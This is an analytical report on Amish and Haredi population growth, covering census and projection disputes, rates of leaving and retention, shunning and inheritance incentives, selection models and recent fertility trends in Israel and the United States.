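The household counts probably overstate growth slightly because, as Donnermeyer acknowledged, settlements that are shrinking or quarrelling may have nobody willing to send in statistics. Even so, his growth rate has held up fairly well. Applied to an earlier estimate of 250,771 Amish in 2010, it would give about 431,000 in 2026, only 2% more than the Young Center's figure. *How Do I Count Thee?* (Donnermeyer 2021), a later paper, calculated doubling times for settlements, households, districts and ordained men, and most were within a few years of 20.

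The best-supported doubling time is 20 to 22 years. If the next few annual estimates also show growth of about 2.5%, it will be hard to keep attributing the slower growth to the counting method. The counts still could not show whether families had become smaller or more young people had left.

### How many Haredim live in Israel?

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives a Haredi population of 750,000 in 2009 and 1,452,350 at the end of 2025. The Haredi share of Israel's population rose from 10% to 14.3% over the same period. The Haredi population grew by 4.2% a year, fast enough to double every 17 years, while Israel's total population grew by 1.9% a year and its non-Haredi Jewish population by 1.4%.

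The yearbook's Haredi figure for 2025 is a projection by Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics, based on its estimate of 948,019 Haredim in 2015. If Haredi families have had fewer children since then than the Bureau expected, or more people have left the community, the figure is too high.

Identifying who is Haredi is difficult. The Bureau's projection relies on its Social Survey, in which Jews place themselves on a scale from Haredi to secular. Malach, Yakir and Kenneth Portal (2026), in *Haredim in Israel 2050*, instead used population and school records, classing people as Haredi if more than half of their family had attended a secondary school under Haredi supervision. By this method, Haredim were 11.5% of Israelis in 2020, compared with 12.6% in the Bureau's figures.

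Malach and colleagues consider their method more accurate, but each method can misclassify people. A survey reaches only a sample, and its results depend on what people call themselves. School records cover far more people but may miss changes in adult life. For example, a man who has left the community could still count as Haredi because most of his family went to Haredi schools, while a woman from a secular family who became Haredi at 25 might not.

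The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs, another Israeli research body, estimates that there were about 1.26 million Haredim in late 2024, or 12.5% of the population, according to Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*. The Bureau's projection implies about 1.39 million for the same date, roughly 10% more. The school-record estimates are much closer to the Institute's figure. Malach and colleagues' shares for 2020 and 2030 imply just under 13% for late 2024, or nearly 1.3 million people.

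Some newer data agree with the old projection, though. Cahaner and Malach also list the number of Haredi residents in each town in 2023, again using the Bureau's figures. The towns add up to about 1.34 million, almost exactly what the projection implies for that year, even though the count leaves out people born before 1935.

School enrolment provides a partial check on the growth rate because it is a count of actual children. About 420,000 pupils attended Haredi schools in 2024/25. Their number had grown by 3.7% a year over the previous decade, somewhat slower than the 4.2% in the population series. Some of the difference may come from pupils moving to non-Haredi schools as they get older, which Cahaner and Malach say happens especially in outlying towns.

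Estimates of the Haredi share of Israel's population range from about 12.5% to 14.3%, and the Haredi population is growing by around 4% a year. By any of these estimates, the share has risen considerably since 2009. The disagreement matters more for projections, because a 10% difference in the starting population carries through to every later year.

Most other Haredim live in the United States, chiefly in Brooklyn, the suburbs and towns north of New York City, and Lakewood, New Jersey. A common estimate of the American population is about 700,000. Adding the smaller communities in Britain, Canada, Belgium and elsewhere would bring the world total to roughly two million. The figures for communities outside Israel are less reliable than the Israeli ones, since researchers usually infer them from evidence such as schools, synagogues and neighbourhoods. The Israeli and foreign communities also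 overlap. Of the 169,366 Haredi men studying full-time in Israel's religious academies in 2023, 7% were not Israeli citizens.

### The official projections

The Bureau expects Israel to have two million Haredim in 2033 and 6,447,638 in 2065, when the total population would be just under 20 million. Haredim would then be 32% of all Israelis, 40% of Israeli Jews and almost half of Israelis under 20. Malach and colleagues made a separate projection up to 2050. The table shows the Haredi share of the population in both projections.

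| Year | Central Bureau of Statistics | Malach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.6% | 11.5% |
| 2030 | 16% | 14.5% |
| 2040 | 20% | 18% |
| 2050 | 24.4% | 22% |
| 2065 | 32% | no projection |

A projection of this kind depends on the assumed rate of leaving, which is fairly easy to work out from the Bureau's age tables. People aged 0 to 44 in 2025 will be 20 to 64 in 2045. The Bureau puts the number of Haredim in this group at 1,264,964 in 2025 and 1,270,587 in 2045. The group grows slightly, even though a few of its members will die. The Bureau must therefore be assuming either that hardly anyone leaves or that converts and immigrants replace those who do. The group aged 0 to 44 in 2045 also stays almost the same size over the following 20 years.

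The totals also roughly indicate what fertility the projection assumes. Between 2055 and 2065, the Haredi population grows by about 3.5% a year. With 29 years between generations, this requires about 2.7 daughters per woman, or roughly five and a half children. The projection therefore assumes that fertility declines somewhat over several decades from the present rate, which Cahaner and Malach put at 6.5 children per woman.

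Less favourable assumptions give a much lower forecast. The Haredi Institute expects Haredim to be only 20–22% of the population in 2065. All Israel News' *Despite world-leading fertility, Israel's demographic forecast shifts as ultra-Orthodox birthrates decline* attributes a forecast with the same range to a smaller starting population of about 1.3 million, a fertility rate that has already fallen to 6.2, and the departure of 13–14% of those raised in the community. If nobody replaced those who left, departures at this rate would alone reduce the Bureau's 2065 total by nearly a fifth.

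Malach and colleagues think that the Haredi Institute's forecast of the Haredi share of the population is too low, partly because it assumes that non-Haredi Jews will keep increasing at their present rate, when their growth has clearly slowed over the past decade. Overestimating non-Haredi growth lowers the projected Haredi share.

According to Jewish News' *Charedim and Arabs set to dominate Israel population*, the Bureau raised its projection for 2059 from 4.5 million Haredim to almost 5.3 million between one edition and the next. The next revision may be downwards, since Malach and colleagues saw preliminary results of a new official projection that resembled their own lower figures.

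The projections for 2030 and 2040 deserve more confidence than those for 2065. Most of the people who will be alive in 2040 have already been born, and the two sets of figures differ by only two percentage points. The forecasts for 2065 range from 20% to 32%, and much of that gap reflects uncertainty about how people who are now children or not yet born will behave.

### Why births stay high after fertility falls

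The Haredi population has a median age of 16, compared with 36 among other Israeli Jews, and 57% of its members are under 20. Only 4% are 65 or older, so deaths are few. Haredim make up 22% of all Israelis under 20 but 4% of those aged 65 and over.

This age structure would keep the population growing for decades even if families became much smaller. Annual births depend on how many women are of childbearing age as well as on how many children each has. Where past birth rates were high, each new generation of mothers is larger than the last. Demographers call the resulting growth population momentum.

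The Bureau puts the number of Haredim aged 20 to 44 at about 435,000 in 2025 and projects 967,000 for 2045. Nearly everyone in the 2045 group is already alive. Because there would be more than twice as many potential mothers, fertility could fall from 6.5 children per woman to about 2.9 and there would still be as many Haredi births in 2045 as in 2025. Even if fertility dropped to replacement level immediately, which nobody expects, the population would roughly double before levelling off, because the large generations now in childhood would go on to replace themselves.

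Momentum also makes headcounts slow to reflect a change in how many children people want. A community whose young couples have decided on three children instead of seven will keep growing for a generation or more, but its birth rate will show the change much sooner.

However, the effect depends on the children staying in the community. If one in seven of the Haredim due to be aged 20 to 44 in 2045 left by then and nobody joined, the rest would need about 3.4 children per woman, instead of 2.9, to match the number of births in 2025.

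## Who leaves: studies of retention

About 85% of children raised in Amish and Haredi homes belong to their parents' community as adults, according to the most widely used estimates. At current family sizes, either community would still grow from within if it kept only half its children. The Amish estimate draws on directories that settlements publish, which record what became of members' children, while researchers in Israel have to rely on surveys and school enrolment for the Haredi one.

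### How many Amish stay?

A settlement directory lists each household and its children, and parents usually report whether a grown child is still Amish. National surveys are harder to use for measuring retention. In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) searched a large federal survey for people who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, had no household telephone or worked in farming. Such a sample might miss a man who has left the church, bought a telephone and taken a job in town.

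*Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) used the 1993 directory for the Geauga settlement in north-east Ohio, which covered 3,768 adult children from 674 families. Of these children, 8.3% were no longer Amish, but the share differed greatly by year of birth.

| Born | Number of people | No longer Amish |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–37 | 181 | 31% |
| 1938–47 | 467 | 17% |
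| 1948–57 | 785 | 11% |
| 1958–67 | 1,036 | 5% |

These figures may slightly overstate how many people left. Greksa and Korbin counted children as non-Amish if their parents gave no status for them and they did not appear in the local directory. These children made up 29% of the supposed leavers, and some probably lived in other Amish settlements. But the youngest group was only 25 to 35 years old, so a few more may have left later. The directory also doesn't distinguish people who declined baptism from those who left after it.

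Greksa and Korbin found a similar decline in studies of other settlements. In Elkhart-LaGrange, Indiana, the share leaving fell from about 18% to 5% between 1920 and 1969. In Holmes County, Ohio, 23% of children born between 1935 and 1944 left, compared with 15% of those born in the following decade. A small Illinois settlement lost 51% between 1936 and 1966, but that estimate comes from only 36 families in a place that had recently split into factions.

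In *Religion and the Family* (2016), the economist James Choy followed the same people over time, which catches most late leavers. He took children aged 8 to 16 in the 1988 directory for the Holmes County settlement and looked them up in the 2010 directory, when they were 30 to 38. He found 93% of them, and just under 15% of those had left. The missing 7% had parents who had died, moved away or left the church. Parents who leave probably take their young children with them, so the true loss may be slightly higher. The Holmes County leaving rate is about three times Geauga's rate for people born roughly a decade earlier, so retention did not rise to the same level everywhere.

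The broadest data come from the demographers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff, who combined 71 directories covering 263,158 people, about 90% of the Amish at the time. In an interview with Penn State, Anderson said about 85% of people born Amish remain, and even fewer seem to have left in recent years. Elizabethtown College also reports 85% or more, but its figure is the share of children who join the church as young adults. This leaves out later departures, although the college's *Population Growth* notes that only a few members leave after baptism.

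Very few outsiders join the Amish. Anderson and Thiehoff searched the directories for non-Amish surnames, asked two well-informed converts to fill in the gaps, and found 154 converts over nearly a century. According to Amish America's *Study*, a blog post on their paper, this equals 0.146% of the baptised members alive in 2010, and many of the converts later left. The count excludes people from closely related plain churches and from Amish congregations in Latin America.

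Retention also varies between affiliations, which are groups of Amish churches with similar rules. In Holmes County, the Andy Weaver churches are more restrictive than the Old Order, and the New Order has the most contact with outsiders. According to *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, the Andy Weaver churches in Ohio kept 97% of their children in 2005, the Old Order 86%, and the New Order 60%. The Washington Examiner's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* also reported losses below 6% among more traditional families.

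If women in all three affiliations had the same number of children, the Andy Weaver churches' growth factor per generation would be 1.6 times that of the New Order. Selection among the Amish would then favour the stricter churches. *Amish Population Pyramids*, a study of the 2010 Holmes County directory, found that the Andy Weaver and Old Order churches both had the age structure of a rapidly growing population.

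### How many Haredim stay?

According to The Jewish Press (2021), Eitan Regev and Gavriel Gordon of the Israel Democracy Institute estimated that about 53,400 Israelis aged 20 to 64 had grown up in Haredi homes but no longer defined themselves as part of Haredi society. The newspaper adds that some 3,000 more leave each year, women almost as often as men. The total is for 2017, according to The Times of Israel's *'Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle'*.

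The Central Bureau of Statistics' totals suggest that Israel had roughly 400,000 Haredim in that age group in 2017, so leavers would have been about 12% of the two groups combined. The yearly figure implies a somewhat higher rate among young people. The Bureau's figure of 435,000 Haredim aged 20 to 44 in 2025 averages about 17,000 for each year of age. If 3,000 leave for every 17,000 who stay, the loss is 15%. This rough estimate matches the 15% that Ynet's *For first time since Israel's founding, population growth falls below 1%* reports from the Taub Center, an Israeli social policy institute.

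These surveys rely on self-description, so a man who has stopped believing would probably still count as Haredi if he wears the same dress, attends the same synagogue and keeps his children in the same schools. Another man might reject the label after moving to a slightly more modern neighbourhood.

School records avoid this problem but miss some of the people who leave. *Trends in Religiosity Among the Jewish Population in Israel* (Weinreb and Blass, 2020) compared enrolment between 2001 and 2015 with the number of pupils each sector's birth rate would produce. The Taub Center reports that the Haredi system had 7.7% fewer pupils than expected, the state-religious system 8.2% fewer, and the secular state system 5.9% more. The Haredi shortfall is a net figure, because children who transfer in offset some of those who transfer out. The data cover only the first eight grades, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's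 *Bucking Trend, Israeli Jews Becoming Less Religious, New Study Shows*, so they also miss people who leave at 18 or 25.

Weinreb and Blass calculated that a 15% loss would lower an official projection for 2059 from about 50 Haredim for every 100 non-Haredi Jews to about 35. The Taub Center's summary describes this as a Haredi share of 35%, but 35 for every 100 others is 26% of all Jews.

Pew Research Center found less leaving in 2024, when it asked Israeli Jews which group they had grown up in and which they belonged to now. Fewer than 1% of all Israeli Jews had grown up Haredi and left. Ynet's *Switching sides* puts the Haredi retention rate at more than 90%, but that figure is imprecise because Pew interviewed only 591 Jews. If 11.4% of them were Haredi, the share JPPI's *Will young Israelis' rightward, traditional shift impact the country's future?* quotes from the Bureau's classification,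 the sample included about 67 Haredim. With a sample that small, a true retention rate of 85% could easily produce a result above 90%.

Pew also found that similarly small shares of Jews had become Haredi and had stopped being Haredi. *First-ever reliable estimate of transitions into and out of Haredi community* (2020), published by Hiddush, a group that campaigns for religious freedom, reports an Israel Democracy Institute finding that far fewer people join Haredi society than leave it. Only a handful of people in Pew's sample had moved in each direction, too few to contradict this finding.

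Most leavers do not become secular. Of the 53,400 in the Institute's estimate, 64% still called themselves religious or very religious. The rest were traditional or secular, or had a mixed way of life. People who leave the other observant groups also tend to move to the next less observant group. In Pew's survey, 9% of Israeli Jews had grown up Dati (religious but not Haredi) and left that group, while only 3% had joined it. Most of those who left became Masorti, or traditional. The Masorti gained about as many people as they lost, and most people who had grown up Masorti and left were now Hiloni, or secular.

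Where leavers go matters for the population models, which assumed that leavers adopt the birth rate of outsiders in general. According to Ynet's report on the Taub Center's research, religious Jewish women in Israel have 3.74 children on average, compared with 1.9 to 2.2 for secular and traditional women. If leavers who remain religious have families of similar size, they bring some of the preference for large families into the host society.

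It is unclear whether the rate of leaving has risen. Tablet's *finding a new path* reports that departures have accelerated over recent decades. The head of Hillel, an organisation that helps leavers, told the magazine that leavers were "very, very rare" when the organisation was founded in 1991. But if a population doubles every 17 years, so will the number of leavers, even if the rate stays the same.

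The available data also cannot show whether the war that began in October 2023 changed the rate. The school records end in 2015 and the Institute's estimate refers to 2017, while Pew asked about switching at any time since childhood. JPPI, a Jewish policy institute, says Israeli public life has become more traditional since the war but sees no mass religious revival. This shift could have raised or lowered Haredi retention.

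### What keeps people in

Young Amish people face milder consequences if they leave before adult baptism than if they leave after it. Those who decline baptism see less of family and friends, and some members may "draw back" from them, especially in the stricter churches. Someone who leaves after baptism has broken a lifelong commitment and may be shunned. Choy writes that members are not allowed to eat with a shunned person or accept gifts from them, but can give them gifts. A shunned person can return by confessing before the congregation.

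The Holmes County affiliations disagree mainly about whom to shun. The Andy Weaver churches permanently shun anyone who leaves. Old Order churches decide case by case and usually don't penalize people who join the Mennonites, a related Anabaptist church with fewer rules. The New Order does not shun people who join another "Bible-believing church". Choy found that leaving was most common in the New Order and least common in the Andy Weaver churches, even after he adjusted for the father's occupation, the value of the family's buildings, the parents' ages, and the child's age and sex.

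He concludes that shunning keeps people in. It probably does, but the Andy Weaver churches also restrict technology more, and New Order families, who belong to a movement that broke away from the Old Order, might have lost more children under any policy. The churches of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, could help separate the effect of shunning from that of restricting technology, because they share the Andy Weaver policy on shunning but allow more modern technology.

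Limited schooling makes it harder to earn a living outside the community. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents had refused to send their children of 14 and 15 to high school, although the state required attendance until 16. The Supreme Court ruled for the parents on grounds of religious freedom, drawing on expert testimony that compulsory high school could destroy the Amish community. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court was deciding the children's future without hearing from most of them.

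The ruling came too late to explain most of the rise in retention. In Geauga, the share leaving had already fallen from 31% to 11% among people who turned 14 before 1972.

Haredi men in Israel spend far longer in education than Amish men, but their lack of secular schooling can similarly limit their options if they leave. One man who left, interviewed by The Times of Israel, could not earn a degree because of gaps in his education and trained as a bookkeeper instead.

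Language may do more to keep outsiders out than to keep members in. Most Amish people speak fluent English, so a young person who leaves does not have to learn a new language. Choy notes that the New Order loses many of its children even though it shares the Amish dialect, and concludes that language barriers alone cannot hold a group together. Language is an obstacle for converts, however. Of the 154 converts Anderson and Thiehoff found, 24 had joined a small network of churches in Maine that worship in English.

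Anyone who wants to marry an Amish church member has to join the church, and the Amish marry at around 21, soon after most of them decide about baptism. If far more men than women left, the women who stayed would have fewer men to marry. In Geauga, 8.5% of men and 8.0% of women left, but in Elkhart-LaGrange men were about twice as likely as women to leave, and Choy also found that boys were more likely than girls to leave in Holmes County.

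Leavers also give up mutual aid. Each Amish congregation has a deacon who manages a fund for members in need, and richer members may have to lend money without interest to help others buy a house or start a business. Relatives help with large families and care for the old and disabled. Choy doubts that this aid protects members better than the public programmes the Amish decline. But the help comes from people a young adult has known all their life, and someone who leaves might have to replace it all at once.

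For many people who leave, the main difficulties are personal. In a study of former Haredim, the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute (2025) describes identity crises, distance from family and community, and emotional and financial strain. Out for Change, an organisation founded by former Haredim, helps about 1,500 people a year with counselling and community programmes.

People who leave the Amish often don't separate from them completely, and most stay close to Amish areas. Some parents rely on their ex-Amish children to run errands by car. Families may also relax shunning at home but observe it when other members are present. One man who had left the very conservative Swartzentruber Amish said his brothers would shun someone in front of the whole family but not in private.

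### Why costly rules might strengthen a church

The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that rules such as bans on cars, fashionable clothes and higher education can make a religious group stronger. As Choy summarises the argument, members together produce things they all enjoy, such as enthusiastic worship or help in hard times. Each person's effort benefits everyone else, so members are tempted to attend and contribute little. Rules against outside pleasures leave members with less to do elsewhere and drive out people who were never very committed.

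A congregation in which 60 committed members give ten hours a week and 40 half-hearted ones give two would average 6.8 hours per member. If a strict new rule drove out 30 of the half-hearted members, the average would rise to 8.9 hours. The congregation would be smaller, but belonging to it would be worth more to a committed member, and perhaps to that member's children.

This argument implies that strict rules should make at least some people more likely to leave. Choy divided the Holmes County children into subsamples to look for such a group, and found that the most lenient affiliation lost the most in every subsample. But he measured only departures from the Amish altogether, so a half-hearted child of Andy Weaver parents who joined an Old Order church would still count as Amish. The strict churches could therefore be losing their less committed members to other Amish churches, much as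 Iannaccone's argument predicts, without this appearing in Choy's figures.

Choy offers another explanation, in which the rules help parents keep their children close. Parents want time and care from their adult children, and they have property to leave them. A threat to disinherit a neglectful son is not believable, because loving parents would relent. The church cannot see how much care he gives, but it can see whether he is a member and can press his parents to disinherit him if he leaves. If he stays, the limits on schooling and technology lower his wage, so he gives up less income when he spends time with his parents instead of working.

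In a simplified example in money terms, a son could earn 100 outside the church and 70 inside it. If he would inherit property worth 40 by staying, he is better off inside, with 110. With an inheritance of 20, he would have 90 and would leave, unless he would give up more than 10 to avoid being shunned. Shunning therefore matters most in families with little property to pass on.

The Holmes County data fit several of the model's predictions. Doubling the value of the parents' buildings lowered a child's chance of leaving by about five percentage points, a large difference when the average is under 15%. Parental wealth had no clear effect on whether children moved to another settlement or out of the state, moves the church does not punish. Choy cautions that wealth might also help children pay for a move, which could hide any effect of the threat to disinherit them.

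He also compares the Amish with the Hutterites, another Anabaptist people with similar beliefs, who own all their property in common. Hutterites use modern farm machinery but restrict family life by eating communally and sending children to a colony kindergarten from the age of two. Choy suggests that each group's rules protect whatever its economy depends on, which is the family for the Amish and the colony for the Hutterites.

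Children of wealthier parents might also stay because they have better prospects inside the church. Choy considers this implausible because Amish rules limit productivity. But he found that the typical Amish household owned buildings worth about as much as the typical Ohio home, despite its members' limited schooling. A young man with an eighth-grade education and a place in his father's workshop may well do better by staying, even if nobody threatens him. Amish parents would probably say their faith is why they want their children to stay in the church, and Choy's data cannot rule that out as the main motive.

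### Does leaving select for people who stay?

The anthropologists Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran suggested that the Amish were becoming genetically better suited to Amish life. In each generation, the young people who like it least leave and almost nobody joins, so any inherited inclination to stay should become more common. Weight and Harpending (2016) quantified this idea in *Some Uses of Models of Quantitative Genetic Selection in Social Science*.

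They supposed that everyone has an "Amish Quotient", or AQ, and that the people with the lowest scores leave. They then applied the breeder's equation, the formula that Collins and Page used for family size:

r = h² × s

Here s is how far the average of those who stay exceeds the average of their whole generation, h² is heritability, and r is the resulting change in the next generation. If the lowest 10% leave, the average AQ of those who stay is about 0.2 standard deviations above their generation's average. With a heritability of 0.5, their children's average is 0.1 standard deviations above it. At that rate, average AQ rises by one standard deviation in ten generations, or 250 years, and the share leaving should fall as AQ rises.

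Weight and Harpending estimated AQ from a personality test taken by 25 Amish and 25 non-Amish men aged 18 to 20 in Daviess County, Indiana, for a study published in 1970. The test measures sixteen traits, and the main pattern of variation across them separated the two groups almost completely. The Amish men described themselves as more conscientious, controlled, traditional and humble than the non-Amish men described themselves.

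Weight and Harpending put the gap at 2.8 standard deviations, which would take 28 generations to develop under their model. Because the Amish have been in America for only about ten, Weight and Harpending concluded that the difference was mostly cultural. But 2.8 is the gap in units of their scale, and the standard deviation within each group was 1.32 units. The gap is therefore about 2.1 standard deviations, which would take about 21 generations. If 20% had left in each generation instead of 10%, as in Lancaster in the early twentieth century, ten generations would produce a difference of about 1.75 standard deviations, not far short of the gap. The case against a genetic explanation is weaker than they thought.

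Other assumptions in the model exaggerate selection, though. It assumes that the people who leave are exactly those with the lowest AQ, whereas Choy's results suggest that parents' property and the church's shunning policy also affect who leaves. If 10% left and the correlation between AQ and the tendency to leave were only 0.3, mean AQ would shift by about 0.03 standard deviations a generation. The personality data cannot show that leavers have lower scores, because they compare Amish men with their neighbours rather than with people who had left.

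The speed of the fall in leaving is a better test. Suppose that everyone in Geauga below a fixed AQ left, and that 31% of one generation did so. With a heritability of 0.5, about 23% of the next generation would leave. Even if children inherited AQ perfectly, about 16% would. In the Geauga table, the share leaving fell to 5% between the oldest and youngest groups, which were born 30 years apart, a little over a generation. The calculation for perfect inheritance also applies to a trait that children take entirely from their parents' example, so selection through leaving cannot account for most of the change, whether it works through genes or upbringing.

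A broader change must have kept many young people in the church who would have left a generation earlier. Greksa and Korbin suggest that the outside world changed much more than the Amish did, which made dress and other marks of Amish identity more distinctive. Young people who work alongside outsiders may also be better able to compare the two ways of life. Wage work may have helped too, because couples no longer needed a farm to stay near their families. Weight and Harpending object that such cultural explanations, though plausible, are difficult to quantify or disprove. None of the research separates the effects of these possible causes.

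Selection may still have a smaller role, since leaving runs in families. If Geauga's children had left independently of their siblings, about 35% of families would have lost at least one, but only 22% did. Of the 674 families, 22 accounted for 37% of leavers. At least one younger child left in 60% of families where the eldest had left, compared with 15% where the eldest had stayed. Shared genes could produce this pattern, but so could an unhappy home, or help with housing and finding work from a sibling who had already left.

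If selection through leaving occurs, it need not favour a desire for large families. Conscientiousness, humility and respect for tradition distinguished the young Amish men in Indiana. People with those traits would probably be more likely than others to have the number of children their church expected, whether that was seven or three.

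## Birth rates and ways of life among those who stay

A community that keeps 85% of its children stops growing if its women have only about 2.4 children each on average. It can therefore keep most of its young people and still lose its demographic advantage if their family lives become much like their neighbours'.

### Haredi fertility since 1955

Haredi fertility in Israel fell from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023, according to Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*. Other Jewish women in Israel averaged 2.2. The official Haredi rate for 2020 was 6.64, according to Israel Hayom's *Israeli birthrate on decline, data shows* (2022).

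A longer series in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) starts much lower, with Haredi fertility at 4.8 in 1955, 7.3 in 2003 and 6.2 in 2023. The report used government records and identified Haredim with an algorithm based on schooling and place of residence.

| Stream | 1955 | High point, 2000–2003 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasidic | 4.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Lithuanian | 3.7 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
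| Sephardi | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| All Haredim | 4.8 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

In less than two generations, Haredi women went from fewer than five children each to more than seven, a rise of two and a half within fifty years. Selection is far too slow to have caused this. In the low-fertility countries Vogl studied, it raised the average by about a tenth of a child. Regev and Miletzky attribute the rise to the "society of learners", the post-war model in which men study Torah full-time, and to the growing religious and social value placed on large families. If a change in communal ideals caused the rise, another change could reverse it.

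Since 2003, Sephardi fertility has fallen by 1.6 children per woman, twice as much as in each of the other two Haredi streams. Sephardim make up about a third of Israel's Haredim, so they account for roughly half of the overall decline. In Elad, a Haredi city with many Sephardi families, fertility fell from 8.5 in 2002 to 5.2 in 2023, while in Bnei Brak it fell only from 6.7 to 6.3. Haredi women in Tel Aviv average 3.4 children. Living among secular people may have led them to have fewer children, or couples who wanted fewer may have been more willing to live there.

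It is unclear whether Haredi fertility is still falling. Cahaner and Malach find no substantial change over the past decade, which would put most of the decline before the mid-2010s, and Regev and Miletzky report the same rate, 6.2, for both 2020 and 2023. But Spitzer (2026), in *How Israel Defied the Second Demographic Transition—Thus Far*, describes the recent decline as rapid. All these rates also exclude women who no longer count as Haredi. If women who want small families are more likely to stop identifying as Haredi, Haredi fertility can hold steady even as the average number of children among women raised in Haredi homes falls.

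### The Taub Center's projection

In December 2025 the Taub Center projected a much steeper fall. Ynet reported it as a drop from 6.48 children per woman to 4.3 within about a decade, but the two figures measure different things. The 6.48 is a total fertility rate, while the 4.3 is completed family size, the number of children that one group of women will have had by the end of their childbearing years.

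The group is Haredi women who were 25 to 29 in 2024 and will be 40 to 44 in 2039. Weinreb (2025), in *Israel 2025*, projects 5.1 children per woman for those five years older, who will reach 40 to 44 in 2034. He would add 0.1 or 0.2 to each figure for births after the early forties.

Weinreb compared five rounds of the Israel Social Survey, spaced five years apart from 2004 to 2024, which record how many children women have had so far. Each round interviewed different people, but women aged 20 to 24 in one round belong to the same generation as those aged 25 to 29 in the next, so he could follow each generation as it aged. To project how many children a young group would have at later ages, he multiplied its average number to date by the proportional increase that slightly older groups had shown between the same ages.

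Haredi women aged 25 to 29 had 2.96 children on average in 2004 and 2.0 in 2024. A projection of 4.3 children per woman assumes that the women in the 2024 group will end up with slightly more than twice as many children as they have now.

This method can underestimate how many children a woman will have if she starts late. Suppose one woman has seven children two years apart, starting at 22, and her younger sister does the same starting at 24. By age 27, the elder has three children and the younger has two. The elder's final total is seven thirds of what she had at 27, so applying her ratio to her sister gives a forecast of 4.7 children instead of seven.

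Non-religious Jewish women in Israel similarly had fewer children by ages 30 to 34, averaging 1.42 in 2004 and 1.17 in 2019. According to Spitzer, additional births at older ages made up for almost all of this decline, and completed families stayed at about two children. Between 2004 and 2014, Haredi women also made up for having fewer births in their twenties by having more in their thirties.

Haredim are marrying later. Regev and Miletzky report that the share of Haredim aged 18 to 24 who were married fell from 46% in 2014 to about 35% in 2024. Only 9% of those aged 25 to 29 were still single, so most were delaying marriage by a few years at most. However, Cahaner and Malach found no substantial change over the past decade in the age at which Haredi women have their first child. If they are right, longer gaps between births would have to explain much of the shortfall in births among women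 in their late twenties, and these women may never make up the difference.

Weinreb expects a real decline mainly because the average number of children has also fallen among women in their thirties, from 5.91 in 2014 to 5.15 in 2024. Fertility declines with age, and he knows of no society that made up the difference after births had dropped at both ages 25 to 29 and 30 to 34. A woman who wants seven children also has less time to delay than one who wants two. But Haredi women still become mothers at 23 or 24 on average, which leaves them more time than the secular women who started at 30.

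The survey includes few Haredi women, and Weinreb gives wide margins of error. The drop among women in their late twenties is too large to be chance alone, but the drop of 0.76 children among women in their thirties could be, because the combined margin of error is about 0.85.

Yearly birth rates also suggest that 4.3 is low. At 2023 rates, a Haredi woman would have 6.2 children. If she had two by her late twenties, as the women in the 2024 survey did, she would have about 4.2 more. The surveyed women would finish with 4.3 only if they had 2.3 more, so Haredi birth rates after the late twenties would have to fall by almost half. Regev and Miletzky's lowest scenario for the coming decades is 5.0. Weinreb's figure of 5.1 for the older group is easier to believe, since those women had already had a large share of their children when they were surveyed.

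Even a fall to 4.3 children per woman would only partly close the gap between Haredi and other Jewish women, because Weinreb expects the others to have fewer children too. Among women who reach their early forties in 2039, he projects about 1.6 children for secular women and 2.3 for non-Haredi religious women, a weighted average of about 1.8. Haredi women would then have about 2.4 times as many children as other Jewish women, compared with about three times as many today. If 85% of their children stayed Haredi, the Haredi population would still grow by a factor of about 1.8 each generation, while other Jews would fall slightly short of replacing themselves.

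### Did Haredi births contribute to the rise in 2026?

Jewish births in Israel rose just after the projection appeared. The Algemeiner's *Israeli Jewish Births Surge in 2026, Defying Fertility Slump Across Wealthy World* (2026) reports 66,753 in the first six months of 2026, 2.6% more than in the same period of 2025. The 137,343 Jewish births in the year to June exceeded every annual total since 1996.

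These official figures do not separate Haredi from other Jewish mothers, but a rough estimate is possible. Regev and Miletzky count 1.31 million Haredim and put the yearly excess of births over deaths at 3.85%. That implies at least 50,000 Haredi births a year, more than a third of the Jewish total. Official projections show the number of Haredim aged 20 to 44 growing by about 4% a year. If family size stayed the same, the extra mothers would raise Jewish births by about 1.5% a year, which is a little over half of the 2026 increase in Jewish births. Allowing for people who leave the community, the share would be about half.

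Counts by city are consistent with this. Green (2025), in *Three Haredi cities at the top of the birth rate in Israel*, lists births registered in the Hebrew year 5785, and The Yeshiva World's *Which Israeli Cities Had the Most Births in 5786?* (2026) covers the following year, up to early September 2026. Between the two years, births rose by 7% in Bnei Brak and almost 9% in Beit Shemesh, compared with 5% nationally. The national increase in this register is about twice the statistics office's figure for the year to June, so the city figures probably overstate the rise too. Young Haredi families are also moving to Beit Shemesh, which probably adds to its births.

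Non-Haredim also contributed to the rise in births. Births in Tel Aviv, where few Haredim live, rose by almost 8%. Births in Jerusalem rose by less than 2%, but little can be inferred from this about Haredi births, because the city's population is 29% Haredi and 38% Arab, according to JNS's *Jerusalem has 1.063 million residents* (2026).

So far there is no sign that women are having more children each. Israel's total fertility rate was 2.87 in 2024, and Srugim's *כמעט מחצית מיהודי העולם כבר בישראל* (2026) gives 2.88 for 2025. Weinreb describes a modest baby boom among Jewish women that began about eleven months after war broke out in October 2023. Couples who had a child sooner because of the war may have fewer later, so a few years of higher birth rates would not refute his projection. The 2029 survey will be a better test, because the women who had two children in their late twenties will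 then be 30 to 34.

### Family size among the Amish

Nobody publishes a yearly fertility rate for the Amish, but researchers' estimates for the larger settlements have mostly been between six and eight children per married woman.

Population growth provides a check on the birth rate. If generations are 29 years apart and 85% of children stay, the growth of 3.5% a year between 2000 and 2017 requires about 6.5 children per woman, and the 3.3% a year between 2017 and 2024 requires 6.2. The 2.5% of the past two years would imply fewer than five, if that slowdown is real and lasts.

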